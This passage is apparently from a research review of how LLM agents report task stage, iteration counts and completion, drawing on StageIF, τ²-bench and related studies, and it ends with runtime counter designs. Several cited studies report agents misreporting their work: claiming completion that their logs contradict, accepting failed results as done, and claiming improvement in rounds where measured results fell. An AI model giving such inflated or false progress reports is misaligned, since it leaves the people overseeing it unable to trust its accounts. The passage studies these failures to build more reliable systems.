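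Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general correction, known as a clustered standard error:

```
clustered SE = sqrt( SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (s_i − m)(s_j − m) )
```

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of scores and m is their mean. The sum runs over every pair of different scores, s_i and s_j, from the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. When scores in a cluster rise and fall together, the sum is positive and the clustered standard error is larger than the ordinary one. Miller found that it was 3.05 times as large on a reading test in which many questions share a passage.

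Extra repeats soon add little precision. In Miller's example, where question difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial, repeating each question endlessly would reduce the variance of the average score by two thirds, and 20 repeats already reduce it by 63%. Making the result much more precise after that requires more questions, which for StageIF means more scenarios.

Wang and colleagues compute their confidence intervals by resampling whole scenarios, which gives an interval of 7.1 to 19.4 points around the 13-point gap between stopping rules. They also use an exact test that flips the signs of the scenarios' results in every possible combination. The six single-step scenarios allow only 64 combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 2 in 64, or about 0.031, however many times the models answer. Neither method shows how well the scenarios represent real work, because the researchers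 wrote the scenarios rather than sampling them from actual use.

### What related benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks test whether agents follow instructions or procedures, but they score different things. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a model's response meets each constraint in 707 long instructions collected from 50 agent applications. *SOPBench* (2025) tests whether agents follow a company's operating procedures when they call tools. *StructFlowBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reply fits the earlier turns of a conversation and, like StageIF, gives every model the same fixed history.

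| Benchmark | Size | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|
| AgentIF | 707 instructions with 11.9 constraints each on average | Code, a language model or both |
| SOPBench | Over 900 test cases with 167 tools in seven customer-service domains | The program code that defines each procedure |
| StructFlowBench | 155 dialogues with 643 turns and 1,775 constraints | GPT-4o, answering yes-or-no questions |

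AgentIF is the benchmark that comes closest to testing stage reports, because some of its constraints apply only under certain conditions. Among the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, the best result on conditional constraints was 41.5%, compared with 59.8% on constraints stated plainly. But AgentIF leaves a conditional constraint out of the score when its condition isn't met, so a tag written at the wrong time wouldn't lower a model's score unless another constraint prohibited it.

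Suppose the agent in the meeting task has moved the meeting but reports COMPLETED before anyone has sent the notices. A check like those in AgentIF could confirm that the reply ends with a permitted tag. SOPBench's method could check whether the agent had the user's approval before it moved the meeting, and StructFlowBench's method could check whether the reply follows from the user's last message. The false report could pass all three checks because none of them compares the stage the model names with the state of the task.

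## Where in a task the reports go wrong

The accuracy of a stage report depends heavily on how far the task has progressed. In tests by Wang and colleagues, most models reported fairly well at the end of a task and badly in the middle. The newest models did well in the middle but often failed to report that a task was finished. In live phone-support conversations, the usual error was a tag with the wrong stage, while in scripted conversations it was a missing tag or a tool call in place of a reply.

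### The middle of a phone-support task

Eleven deployments worked through all 114 telecom tasks in τ²-bench. Seven wrote the tag at 93.2–100% of the points where one was due. The other four, deepseek-v4-flash, deepseek-v4-pro, glm-5.1 and qwen3.8-max, mostly left it out.

The table gives the percentage of correct reports for the seven models that usually complied. Wang and colleagues divided the middle of each task, where the true stage is POST_OBS, into fifths, and the table shows the first and last fifths. The figures for gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-astra are those without the JSON wrapper.

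| Deployment | Before acting | First fifth of the middle | Last fifth of the middle | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 90.6 | 12.4 | 4.7 | 88.9 |
| gpt-5.5 | 99.4 | 21.7 | 7.3 | 87.3 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 79.5 | 30.5 | 5.1 | 84.1 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 95.5 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 67.5 |
| grok-4.6 | 96.4 | 55.8 | 57.9 | 92.9 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 98.6 | 67.2 | 77.8 | 63.8 |
| gpt-6-astra | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 48.1 |

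Over the whole middle stretch, gpt-4.1 was right at 5.8% of checkpoints and gpt-5.5 at 11.5%. These two and claude-sonnet-5 became less accurate as the work went on, even though the correct answer stayed the same. Nearly all of gpt-4.1's decline came early, and its accuracy was down to 2.2% in the second fifth of the stretch. But grok-4.6 and gpt-5.6-sol were about as accurate in the last fifth as in the first, and gemini-3.8-flash improved.

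The three weakest deployments rarely omitted the tag mid-task, and 94.0–99.6% of their errors there were well-formed tags with the wrong value. Five deployments, the first five in the table, did worst mid-task. Of their well-formed but wrong tags at that point, 82–90% were stale, naming a stage from before the agent's first change, and the other 10–18% reported COMPLETED too early.

That smaller share still matters because there were so many errors. gpt-4.1 was wrong at about 94% of its mid-task checkpoints. If its errors divided in the same way, it wrote COMPLETED at roughly 9–17% of those checkpoints. In a long conversation, a runtime that stopped on that word could have stopped too early at any of several points.

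Some of the stale values may be excusable. A telecom agent typically changes one setting, then asks the customer to check something on the phone. NEEDS_INFO accurately describes that question, but the answer key requires POST_OBS from the first change onward. READY is harder to defend, because the instructions reserve it for use before anything has changed. The published percentages combine the two values, so they don't show how many of the errors are NEEDS_INFO. However, gpt-6-astra chose POST_OBS every time, so the intended reading can't have been very hard to find.

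Errors also clustered within runs. Among runs with at least two mid-task reports, gpt-4.1 got all of those reports wrong in 73 of 109 runs, gpt-5.5 in 64 of 95 and claude-sonnet-5 in 43 of 98. These three deployments got them all right in at most 4% of their runs, while gemini-3.8-flash got them all right in 41% of its runs and all wrong in 18%.

Runs in which every report was wrong were most common in picture-messaging tasks, which tend to combine several faults. gpt-5.5 got every report wrong in 41 of 48 picture-messaging runs, compared with 6 of 16 runs about loss of phone service. A model that has just written a stale tag will probably write another, so waiting for a second report is of limited use to a developer.

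### Caution at the finish

The shift in the weak point from mid-task reports to reports after completion is clearest in OpenAI's models. Mid-task accuracy rose from 5.8% for gpt-4.1 to 11.5% for gpt-5.5, 42.3% for gpt-5.6-sol and 100% for gpt-6-astra. Across the same models, accuracy after completion fell from 88.9% to 87.3%, 67.5% and 48.1%.

Two models from other companies resemble gpt-6-astra. gemini-3.8-flash was right at 74.1% of mid-task checkpoints but 63.8% of those after completion, and claude-opus-5 fell from 94.7% to 63.6%. The claude-opus-5 figures cover 106 tasks because an interruption changed the model playing the customer after the first eight. In a trial of only eight tasks, claude-fable-5.1 was right at 78% of mid-task checkpoints and claude-sonnet-5 at 6%.

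These comparisons don't isolate the effect of a newer model, because the reasoning settings and the model that played the customer also differed between deployments.

The low scores for the completed stage seem more reasonable on closer inspection. The next table separates hand-off tasks, which end when the agent transfers the customer, from the rest. It then divides the rest by whether the customer had confirmed the fix, according to Wang and colleagues' keyword test. The third row is the totals minus the first two rows.

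| Situation | gpt-6-astra reported COMPLETED | gemini-3.8-flash reported COMPLETED |
|---|---|---|
| After a hand-off | 0 of 18 | 8 of 20 |
| Other tasks, no confirmation from the customer | 0 of 42 | 0 of 19 |
| Other tasks, customer has confirmed | 65 of 75 | 52 of 55 |
| All completion checkpoints | 65 of 135 | 60 of 94 |

Of gpt-6-astra's 70 errors, 60 came either after a hand-off or before the customer had confirmed the fix. The errors before confirmation are weak evidence of poor judgment, because the model often didn't yet have the information to tell that the problem was gone.

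The hand-off errors seem to come from an ambiguity in the COMPLETED tag. The instructions define it as the stage at which nothing remains to do. After a transfer, this agent has no work left, but the customer's phone still doesn't work. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models interpret the tag as "issue resolved", which would explain why gpt-6-astra never used it after a transfer. They caution that this is only an association. A developer could reduce the ambiguity by specifying whether the tag describes the agent's part of the work or the customer's problem.

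claude-sonnet-5, an older model and one of the weakest in the middle of tasks, was also cautious before confirmation, reporting COMPLETED at only 3 of 29 such checkpoints outside the hand-off tasks. Its overall score after completion was higher partly because these checkpoints were a smaller share of its total (29 of 226, compared with 42 of 135 for gpt-6-astra). Some of the apparent decline across generations may therefore come from differences in the situations each model met.

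The caution largely disappears when the agent can see the result. In StageIF, where the last tool result confirms that the work is done, claude-opus-5 was right at 98.8% of completion checkpoints. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the same for gpt-6-astra in a simulated robotics test. The model controlled a two-armed robot, inspected the scene through cameras and ended each attempt by stating whether it had succeeded. It reported success in 54 of its 55 successful attempts.

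That test gave the agent an advantage, because it could wait until it was sure before making its one report, while a τ²-bench agent must report in every reply. The test also showed the opposite error, in which agents claimed success on attempts they had failed. gpt-6-astra did this in three of its 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did it in 13 of 38 with one agent program and 11 of 41 with another.

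### Missing tags in scripted tasks

StageIF scores NEEDS_INFO and READY separately. The next table gives the percentage of correct reports at each stage, averaged over the XML and JSON formats. The gap is the score at COMPLETED minus the combined score for the other three stages.

| Deployment | NEEDS_INFO | READY | POST_OBS | COMPLETED | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 31.5 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 66.2 | 44.3 |
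| deepseek-v4-pro | 81.9 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 75.0 | 41.1 |
| glm-5.1 | 62.5 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 59.0 | 34.5 |
| gpt-5.5 | 57.7 | 58.2 | 34.5 | 54.4 | 4.2 |
| qwen3.5-122b-a10b | 83.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.2 | 38.4 |
| qwen3.5-35b-a3b | 21.7 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 97.9 | 89.3 |
| qwen3.6-27b | 70.2 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 54.6 | 29.4 |

Six of the seven deployments have gaps of 29 to 89 points, much larger than chance differences between the 12 scenarios would explain. The interval for gpt-5.5 is –2.6 to 11.5 points, which includes zero.

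Errors start earlier here than "mid-task" suggests. Every deployment except gpt-5.5 did very badly at READY, when the agent has all the details but has changed nothing. At both READY and POST_OBS, the next step of the job is a tool call, but the agent is supposed to speak to the user first. At NEEDS_INFO, where the agent has to ask a question anyway, five of the seven deployments were right more than half the time.

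The errors themselves also differ from those on τ²-bench. In a later batch of StageIF runs with the same instructions, Wang and colleagues counted what the seven deployments did at READY and POST_OBS:

| Outcome | Share of checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Tool call in place of a report | 48.1% |
| Reply without a tag | 25.4% |
| Malformed tag | 10.7% |
| Correct report | 11.4% |

The remaining 4% or so are well-formed tags with the wrong value. In the XML half of the main test, wrong values reached 13.6% at POST_OBS and stayed below 2% at the other stages. In the meeting task, a typical StageIF error would be sending the notices without checking with the user, or asking about them without adding the tag. A typical τ²-bench error would be writing READY after the meeting had moved.

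Part of this difference comes from which models each analysis includes. Three of the four deployments that almost never wrote the tag on τ²-bench are in the StageIF table but not in the τ²-bench one. Removing the models that omit tags naturally makes wrong values look more important. gpt-5.5 is the only deployment in both tables, and its errors were similar in the two settings. In StageIF, it wrote some kind of tag at 80.2% of the checkpoints before completion, but only 43.3% of its turns there had a correct report. Most of its failures were therefore faulty tags, not missing ones. (These two figures, like those in the next paragraph, cover all the prompt versions in the main test.)

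The deployments with large gaps also failed in different ways. qwen3.5-122b-a10b and qwen3.6-27b mainly failed by calling a tool when they should have replied. When they called no tool, they reported almost as well before completion as after it, with differences of only 1.8 and 5.6 points. qwen3.5-35b-a3b mostly replied but left out the tag. Even when it called no tool, it reported correctly only 14.3% of the time before completion, compared with 97.7% at the end.

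Newer models had smaller gaps in StageIF, as they did in the middle of τ²-bench tasks. Wang and colleagues later measured gaps of 19.3 points for glm-5.3 and 6.8 points for claude-opus-5.

### A shorter task, another language and an earlier study

The pattern could have come from StageIF's two-step tasks or its Chinese text. The next table shows the results of two repeat tests, one with single-step IT-helpdesk tasks and one in English. Both used nine deployments and only the XML tag.

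| Deployment | One step: before completion | One step: completed | English: before completion | English: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 40.8 | 100 | 23.9 | 100 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 55.4 | 100 | 34.9 | 100 |
| glm-5.1 | 60.4 | 100 | 45.4 | 97.5 |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.2 | 100 | 74.7 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 61.8 | 97.5 | 40.8 | 62.1 |
| gpt-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 81.5 | 92.9 |
| qwen3.5-122b-a10b | 46.7 | 100 | 38.9 | 100 |
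| qwen3.5-35b-a3b | 31.7 | 100 | 37.1 | 97.1 |
| qwen3.6-27b | 54.2 | 100 | 30.8 | 100 |

The gap was statistically significant for seven deployments in the one-step test and for eight in English. In the one-step test, gpt-4.1 and gpt-5.5 made almost no mistakes. The other seven must have gone wrong at NEEDS_INFO or READY, because a one-step task never reaches POST_OBS. The decline can therefore occur without half-finished work.

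In the main table, six of the seven deployments scored only 54–75% at COMPLETED, but in English, with the XML tag alone, they reached 92.9–100%. The JSON format probably accounts for much of that difference, though the change of language may have contributed. If the format is responsible, the main table understates how well these models report completion in a format they handle easily, and the true gap is wider.

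Before building StageIF, Wang and colleagues ran a preliminary study of four scenarios, and its results suggested the same pattern. In each scenario, the agent had to ask the user for missing details. They ran each scenario five times on each of 22 model endpoints and scored the agent's report at an intermediate point and at the end. Of the 440 runs, 263 (59.8%) had a valid report at the intermediate point and 417 (94.8%) had one at the end. Sixteen endpoints did worse at the intermediate point than at the end, three did equally well at both, and three did better at the intermediate point.

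All 172 reporting failures that Wang and colleagues classified were omissions. At another 15 intermediate points, the model called a tool. The study used only one value for unfinished work and one for finished work, so it could not detect confusion between READY and POST_OBS. It also could not separate the effect of the stage from that of the prompt or the subject matter. Wang and colleagues treat the study only as the motivation for StageIF.

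### Tags where none belongs

A model may score well at COMPLETED only because it adds the tag to anything that sounds like a closing message. That would also explain why models wrongly added the tag after the user's final thanks, which happened about 2,000 times across the nine deployments. The reply was usually a line of courtesy followed by the tag, but in 121 cases the tag was the entire reply, so a runtime that hides tags would show the user an empty message.

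deepseek-v4-pro added a tag to 86.7% of first replies, where none was due, but reported correctly at only 5.8% of READY checkpoints. qwen3.5-122b-a10b tagged 49.6% of first replies and every reply to a thank-you, but never reported correctly at READY or POST_OBS. These models could clearly write the tag, but they wrote it at the start and end of the conversation, whether or not it was due, and failed to deliver it in the middle.

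### Progress reports in other settings

Progress reporting looks much easier in an older study of agents that operate phone apps. In *Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason*, Bishop, Li and colleagues (2024) prompted Google's PaLM 2 after each step to summarize what it had done so far and judge whether the task was complete. Human annotators checked the answers on 40 Android tasks and accepted 87.4% of the progress summaries and 97.3% of the completion judgments.

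The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most steps come before the end of a task and always answering "not done" would have scored 92.8%. PaLM 2 correctly answered "done" on 81.0% of the steps where the task was complete. Even a few mistakes per hundred steps can cut many tasks short, since one false "done" ends the task. When Bishop and colleagues ran the same agent on all 135 tasks in their benchmarks, it stopped prematurely on 16.3% of them.

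The study also made reporting easier. It asked each question in its own prompt, so the model didn't have to remember a tag while serving a customer and couldn't call a tool instead of answering. The annotators judged free text, which can be acceptable in more ways than a choice among four labels. PaLM 2's high scores are therefore no evidence that it would have done better than gpt-4.1 on τ²-bench.

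For models released since September 2026, the closest evidence comes from simulated housework. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including gpt-6.1-sol, gpt-6.1-terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 100 tasks in a virtual home. Before each action, the model listed the task requirements it had satisfied and gave its confidence in that list. The simulator sometimes interfered, for example by making the agent drop an object or keeping a door shut when the agent tried to open it.

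All eight models became less reliable as the tasks went on. In the later stages, they overestimated how much they had completed by 10.6–22.0 percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the early reports were easier because "nothing done yet" is usually correct at first. Later, the agent has to check whether each new action worked and whether its earlier achievements still hold.

Models often failed the second check. In one task, a DeepSeek model picked up a mop and correctly reported progress. The simulator then made it drop the mop, and the model reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed.

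In most of these errors, the model named a stage that was too late, whereas models in the middle of a τ²-bench task usually named one that was too early. We can't tell why, because the tasks and the form of the report differ too much. But the results are evidence against a simple correction, such as assuming that an agent is always further along than it reports.

Final reports are also unreliable, whether the task failed or succeeded. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) tested whether agents could tell if a service had put something in the right place by a deadline. The service failed in 23 of 56 trials, and the agents accepted 21 of those failures as complete. In 20 of the 21, the agent had first read back some information about the result, so checking did not guarantee a correct report. Nine of the 33 trials in which the service succeeded ended without a completion report.

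Coding agents' reports were more reliable when they admitted failure than when they claimed success. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the coding agents' final reports with the record of their work. Nine reports contradicted the record, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or only partial success contradicted it. In one case, a Qwen3.6 agent called its web-research program complete and validated one round after receiving feedback that the program's citations didn't match.

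Some agents finish a task but never report it. In the simulated tasks of *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), an agent must reach a goal and then submit a report to end the episode. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but submitted no report in 201 of them, while Gemini-3.1-Pro failed to report in only four. After reaching the goal, the InternVL agent mostly kept moving around, so it had not simply run out of time as it finished.

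## Wrong iteration counts, repeated steps and loops that do not end

A model has more chances to get an iteration number wrong than a stage, because the number changes every round while a stage can stay the same for many turns. This is true even though the model only has to add one each time. A format check can reject a stage called ALMOST_DONE because it isn't on the list of allowed stages, but iteration numbers have no fixed list, so a 7 passes even when the correct number is 8.

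StageIF doesn't require agents to report an iteration number, so the evidence here comes from related tasks, such as keeping a running total or collecting a set number of items.

### A count that drifts in a drafting loop

Suppose an agent writes a report and revises it for up to ten rounds, ending each draft with `<iteration>N</iteration>`. During the run, one call fails, and the runtime later shortens the conversation.

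| Call | What happens | Drafts received so far | Number the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First draft | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Revision | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | The connection fails and no draft arrives | 2 | – |
| 4 | The runtime tries again and gets the revision | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | The runtime replaces the old drafts with a summary, then gets another revision | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | Revision | 5 | 3 |

At call 4, the model's number matches the count of drafts but not the count of calls. Either count could be right, depending on what the developer means by an iteration. At call 5, the model wrongly writes 2, as if there had been only one earlier draft, because the summary includes the latest text but not its number. At call 6, it correctly adds one but starts from the wrong number, so it writes 3.

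If the runtime uses the model's number to enforce the limit of ten, this loop will run too long. If the runtime also shortens the conversation every few rounds, the number could keep dropping back and never reach ten.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model updates the count correctly 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. The chance that the count is still right after 50 updates is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 60%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run falls to a chosen level:

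```
number of steps = ln(chosen chance) ÷ ln(accuracy per step)
```

| Accuracy per update | Chance of no error in 50 updates | Updates until the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% | 14 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 693 |

Real counts won't follow this table exactly. A model that can see its numbered drafts might fix a gap in the numbering, or two mistakes might cancel out, but one error can also make the next more likely.

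Sinha and colleagues tested this by having models keep a running total. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers from −99 to 99 to common words. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to the total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a below 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

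The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even with a flawless history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation also reduced accuracy.

Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. In a separate test of how many steps a model could complete in one reply, GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Adding one is also easier than adding −47, so a current model should be able to keep a simple count for a long time if it can see the previous number. However, the models in these tests had nothing else to do, while an agent has to keep count while doing its task.

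### Quotas and repeated work

An agent with a quota has to keep a count and avoid counting the same item twice. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called PushBench. In its main tasks, the agent searches the files of three Python projects for items that fit a description and submits their identifiers. The target is 10, 25, 50 or 100 items, and a hidden checker counts each valid item only once.

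Cai and colleagues define the error in a reported count as follows:

```
error = |reported count − accepted count| ÷ target
```

For example, an agent with a target of 50 might submit 45 valid identifiers, including five repeats, and report 45. The checker has accepted only 40, so the error is 5 ÷ 50, or 0.1. The study's main results concern success, repeated submissions and early stopping, so they are better evidence of how agents lose progress than of how often agents misreport it.

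The next table shows the percentage of 36 tasks completed when the agent ran on LangGraph, a widely used framework. In the second column of results, the program prevented the agent from finishing below the target. In the third, it also tracked the agent's progress.

| Model | Ordinary loop | No early finish | Progress tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 8.3 | 2.8 | 72.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 30.6 | 38.9 | 72.2 |
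| gpt-5.4 | 16.7 | 22.2 | 77.8 |

Preventing agents from finishing early helped little, partly because many were repeating steps without making progress. In the ordinary loop, gpt-4.1-mini reached its step limit in 33 of the 36 tasks. gpt-5.4 stopped early in 21 tasks, but preventing this led to only two more successes.

Besides keeping count, the tracking program removed repeated submissions, recorded which search pages the agent had seen, and kept a buffer of items from earlier searches for later submission. In another test with gpt-4.1, removing repeats was no better than refusing an early finish, while recording pages raised success to 44.4%. Removing the buffer from the full program lowered success by 27.8 points. A good part of the improvement therefore came from the program doing some of the agent's work.

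Cai and colleagues also gave the larger targets to two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with gpt-5.4. Each completed seven of nine tasks with a target of 50 and three of nine with a target of 100. Prompting them to keep a checklist of accepted items, repeats, searched pages and the number remaining did not change these results, though nine tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Both agents could query the checker for their status at any time, so losing count can't fully explain the failures.

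A second set of tasks consisted of small data-checking jobs. Without progress tracking, the agents built on the ordinary loop completed none of these tasks, even when the target was three jobs. This result is more dramatic but is weaker evidence about counting, because gpt-5.4 never had a job accepted and so failed before it had any accepted jobs to count.

### Mistaking old states for new ones

To avoid repeating work, a model has to recognize states it has already reached. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to solve puzzles in which rules convert one set of resources into another. As the model searches for a solution, it must label each set it reaches as new or already visited. The researchers used code to replay 24,000 responses and find the first error in each.

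Of the 5,318 first errors, 4,904 (92%) occurred at steps that called for one of these labels, though not all of them were necessarily confusions between new and visited. In 3,602 cases (68% of first errors), the model reversed the label and got everything else right. Steps that called for one of these labels made up 57% of all the points where an error could occur.

Fewer than 0.3% of these steps had errors. But the average response had about 73 such steps before its first error or its end, and about one response in five went wrong at one of them. In one model, more training cut reversed labels from 184.5 to 0.66 per 10,000 steps.

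When the researchers let models continue after one of these errors, the models still reached a valid plan in 87% of cases. The errors can do more harm when an agent works with real tools, because it may already have sent a second notice by the time it recovers.

### Claims of progress between rounds

An agent can count its rounds correctly and still be wrong about what they achieved. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent edited a website to increase sign-ups. Each run lasted six rounds, and a simulator that the agent couldn't access calculated the number of sign-ups after each edit. Across nine runs, the agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups fell or stayed the same in 56% of them.

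In one run, the agent's first three edits simplified the sign-up process and rewrote the landing page, raising sign-ups from 33 to 104. Sign-ups fell to 91 after it added customer endorsements and another email field, but the agent reported that all six rounds had helped.

Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding which edits to keep, with three runs of each.

| Who decides | Highest sign-ups, average | Final sign-ups, average |
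|---|---|---|
| The agent | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that reads the edits | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| A program that measures sign-ups | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The last row can't show a decline, because the program kept only edits that increased sign-ups. Of the edits the stronger model accepted, 44% reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 37.5% of the edits that increased them. In another task, where success meant meeting five requirements that the judge could check on the page, it accepted no useless edits. When the agent approved its own edits in that task, it accepted all of them, including the half that brought no improvement.

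The agent made each of these claims before the simulator measured the result, so they are closer to forecasts than to reports of finished work. An agent would be unlikely to submit an edit that it expected to fail. The study is also a small pilot with one agent model, and its simulator rewarded removing email verification, which a real company might regret. Still, it shows why a program shouldn't treat an agent's claim of "improved" as a measurement.

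*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) includes a similar case from a longer loop, in which GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote its own instructions. The model claimed a "significant improvement" in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation from version 49 to version 50, but the edit mostly swapped adjectives and section labels.

### What failure surveys count

MAST, a classification by Cemri and colleagues (2025), divides the failures of systems with several cooperating models into 14 types. Three of these types concern repetition and stopping, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives their shares.

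| Type | Meaning | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | The agent repeats earlier steps without making progress | 15.7% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | The agent doesn't recognize that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| Premature termination | The agent stops before the task is complete | 6.2% |

By these figures, doing too much was more common than stopping too soon. The exact shares are less certain because they have changed between versions, so *Maat* (2026) omits them.

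Repetition alone is also a poor sign of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found it in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. An agent may have good reason to rerun a test after changing the code. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a "step loop" only when the agent repeats steps without justification.

Other researchers have adapted MAST in ways that make totals hard to compare. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which covers single agents that operate a computer, divides repetition into failures to make a new plan and failures to use feedback. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) has no equivalent category because the agents it covers keep separate histories and don't share a process whose steps they could repeat.

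Two surveys from October 2026 draw on problems that developers reported on GitHub. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) classified 1,196 failures from 229 projects and placed 77.3% of them in the "iterative execution and refinement" stage. In research papers, the share was 30.7%.

The 77.3% covers failures at any point between an agent's planning and its final answer, not just runaway loops. The largest single type of failure was a broken or unavailable outside tool. Failures of self-regulation, which include pointless retries, made up 11.6% of the GitHub cases. The category that includes lost context made up 4.1%, compared with 19.9% in research papers. Li, Bahsoon and Chen caution that these shares reflect what people report, not how often agents fail. People may not notice when an agent forgets a detail, but they can easily paste a tool's error message into a bug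 report.

Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give memory a larger role. They examined 944 resolved issues from 21 popular projects and found that coordination and execution problems were the most common. The most frequent causes were faults in the workflow, tool connections and memory. Lost state may cause more trouble in their sample because it includes only multi-agent systems, where one agent's information has to reach another.

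### Loops without a limit

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 Python agent projects for loops that could continue indefinitely. Their tool traces how one model call can lead to another and checks whether a limit covers that path. It flagged 340 loops. A language model narrowed these to 74, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of them across 47 projects.

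The most common fault, a retry without a limit, accounted for 17 of the 68. Another 16 were repeated tool calls, and 14 were agent-to-agent conversations with no limit on turns. In 26 cases, the model's output determined when the loop would end.

An assistant published by NVIDIA can get stuck in a loop that does not end. When the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." and calls the model again. If the replies stay empty, the program keeps calling, and the conversation grows with every call. A runtime that calls the model again whenever a stage tag is missing would have the same flaw unless it limited the number of retries.

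A program can also have a limit in the wrong place. Suppose an evaluator returns work to an agent until the work passes. A cap of ten turns on each attempt doesn't limit the number of attempts.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but the scan could not find every such loop. It covered eight frameworks and excluded cases where an agent makes no progress for reasons that the code doesn't reveal. When the researchers checked the results of two other methods, they found seven more loops that their tool had missed. The scan also identifies only code that could run forever and doesn't show how often it has done so.

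### A counter and a cap

The runtime can avoid these counting problems by keeping the number itself. The drafting loop needs two counters:

```
drafts = 0    # valid drafts received
calls  = 0    # all calls to the model, including retries

while drafts < 10 and calls < 15:
    calls = calls + 1
    reply = ask_model(history, round = drafts + 1)
    if reply is a valid draft:
        drafts = drafts + 1
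        save(reply)
```

The program gives the model the current round number, so a shortened conversation can't change it. The second limit is necessary because the first wouldn't stop the loop if every reply were empty. If the program might restart partway through, it should also store both counters on disk.

When the loop ends, the program has counted the drafts but hasn't checked whether any of them is good. The tenth may be worse than the sixth, as on Park and Choi's website, so the program should save earlier versions and, where possible, measure their quality. It should also record which limit ended the run, since a run that stopped after 15 calls with four drafts is different from one that stopped after ten drafts.

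Reaching a step limit can be a useful warning that an agent's answer is wrong. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested agents on questions that required a chemistry simulator. All six GPT-5.1 runs that reached the limit of 24 steps gave wrong answers. But only 50.5% of the runs that finished in five to seven steps were right.

Agents with a generous cap may still stop well before reaching it. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found that agents themselves ended 65.6% of their runs on AutoLab, a set of long tasks, after using a median of 32% of the budget. They tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not their results were still improving.

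In *SkillHorizon* (2026), agents stopped early much more often as the workload grew. The researchers counted failed final answers that were submitted with less than a quarter of the work complete and more than 60% of the budget unused. These made up 2.4% of failed answers in the tasks labeled 64K and 47.5% in the much larger tasks labeled 1M. A larger budget would not have helped those runs, because the agents left most of the existing one unused.

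## What causes the errors, and which prompt changes help

A model might omit or misstate the stage for several reasons, each suggesting a different remedy. Wang and colleagues tried these remedies in StageIF, mostly by changing the prompt while keeping the scripted conversation the same.

| Possible cause | Change that should help |
|---|---|
| The model has lost track of the instruction | Repeat it just before the reply |
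| It can't work out the stage | State the stage in the prompt |
| It can't produce the format | Ask for a plain sentence instead of a tag |
| It reasons too little | Turn reasoning on |
| It acts when it should report | Take away the tool it would call |

None of these changes generally closed the gap between reports on unfinished and finished tasks, but the results make some causes less likely than others. All of this evidence is indirect, because the researchers changed the model's inputs and counted its outputs without observing its internal state.

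### Supplying the stage, or removing the choice

Adding a line to the prompt that stated the current stage made little difference, even though the model then only had to copy the stage into the tag. gpt-5.5 gained 4.0 points, while qwen3.6-27b scored 1.2 points lower, which could be chance. For each of the six deployments with a clear gap, the upper end of the confidence interval for the improvement was at most a sixth of the gap.

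Another version fixed the tag at `<stage>active</stage>`, so the models no longer had to choose a value. Four deployments did worse by 12.3 to 22.0 points, and the other three showed no clear change. This suggests that choosing a value was not the main difficulty.

Any mismatch between the word "active" and a finished task can explain little of the decline. In a later batch, Wang and colleagues replaced the word with the meaningless code "qzx", which made little difference in five deployments and helped slightly in two. Using a constant tag also removes the definitions of the four stages from the prompt. One definition mentions waiting for the user's confirmation, so without it the models may have been less likely to stop and speak. The study did not test this.

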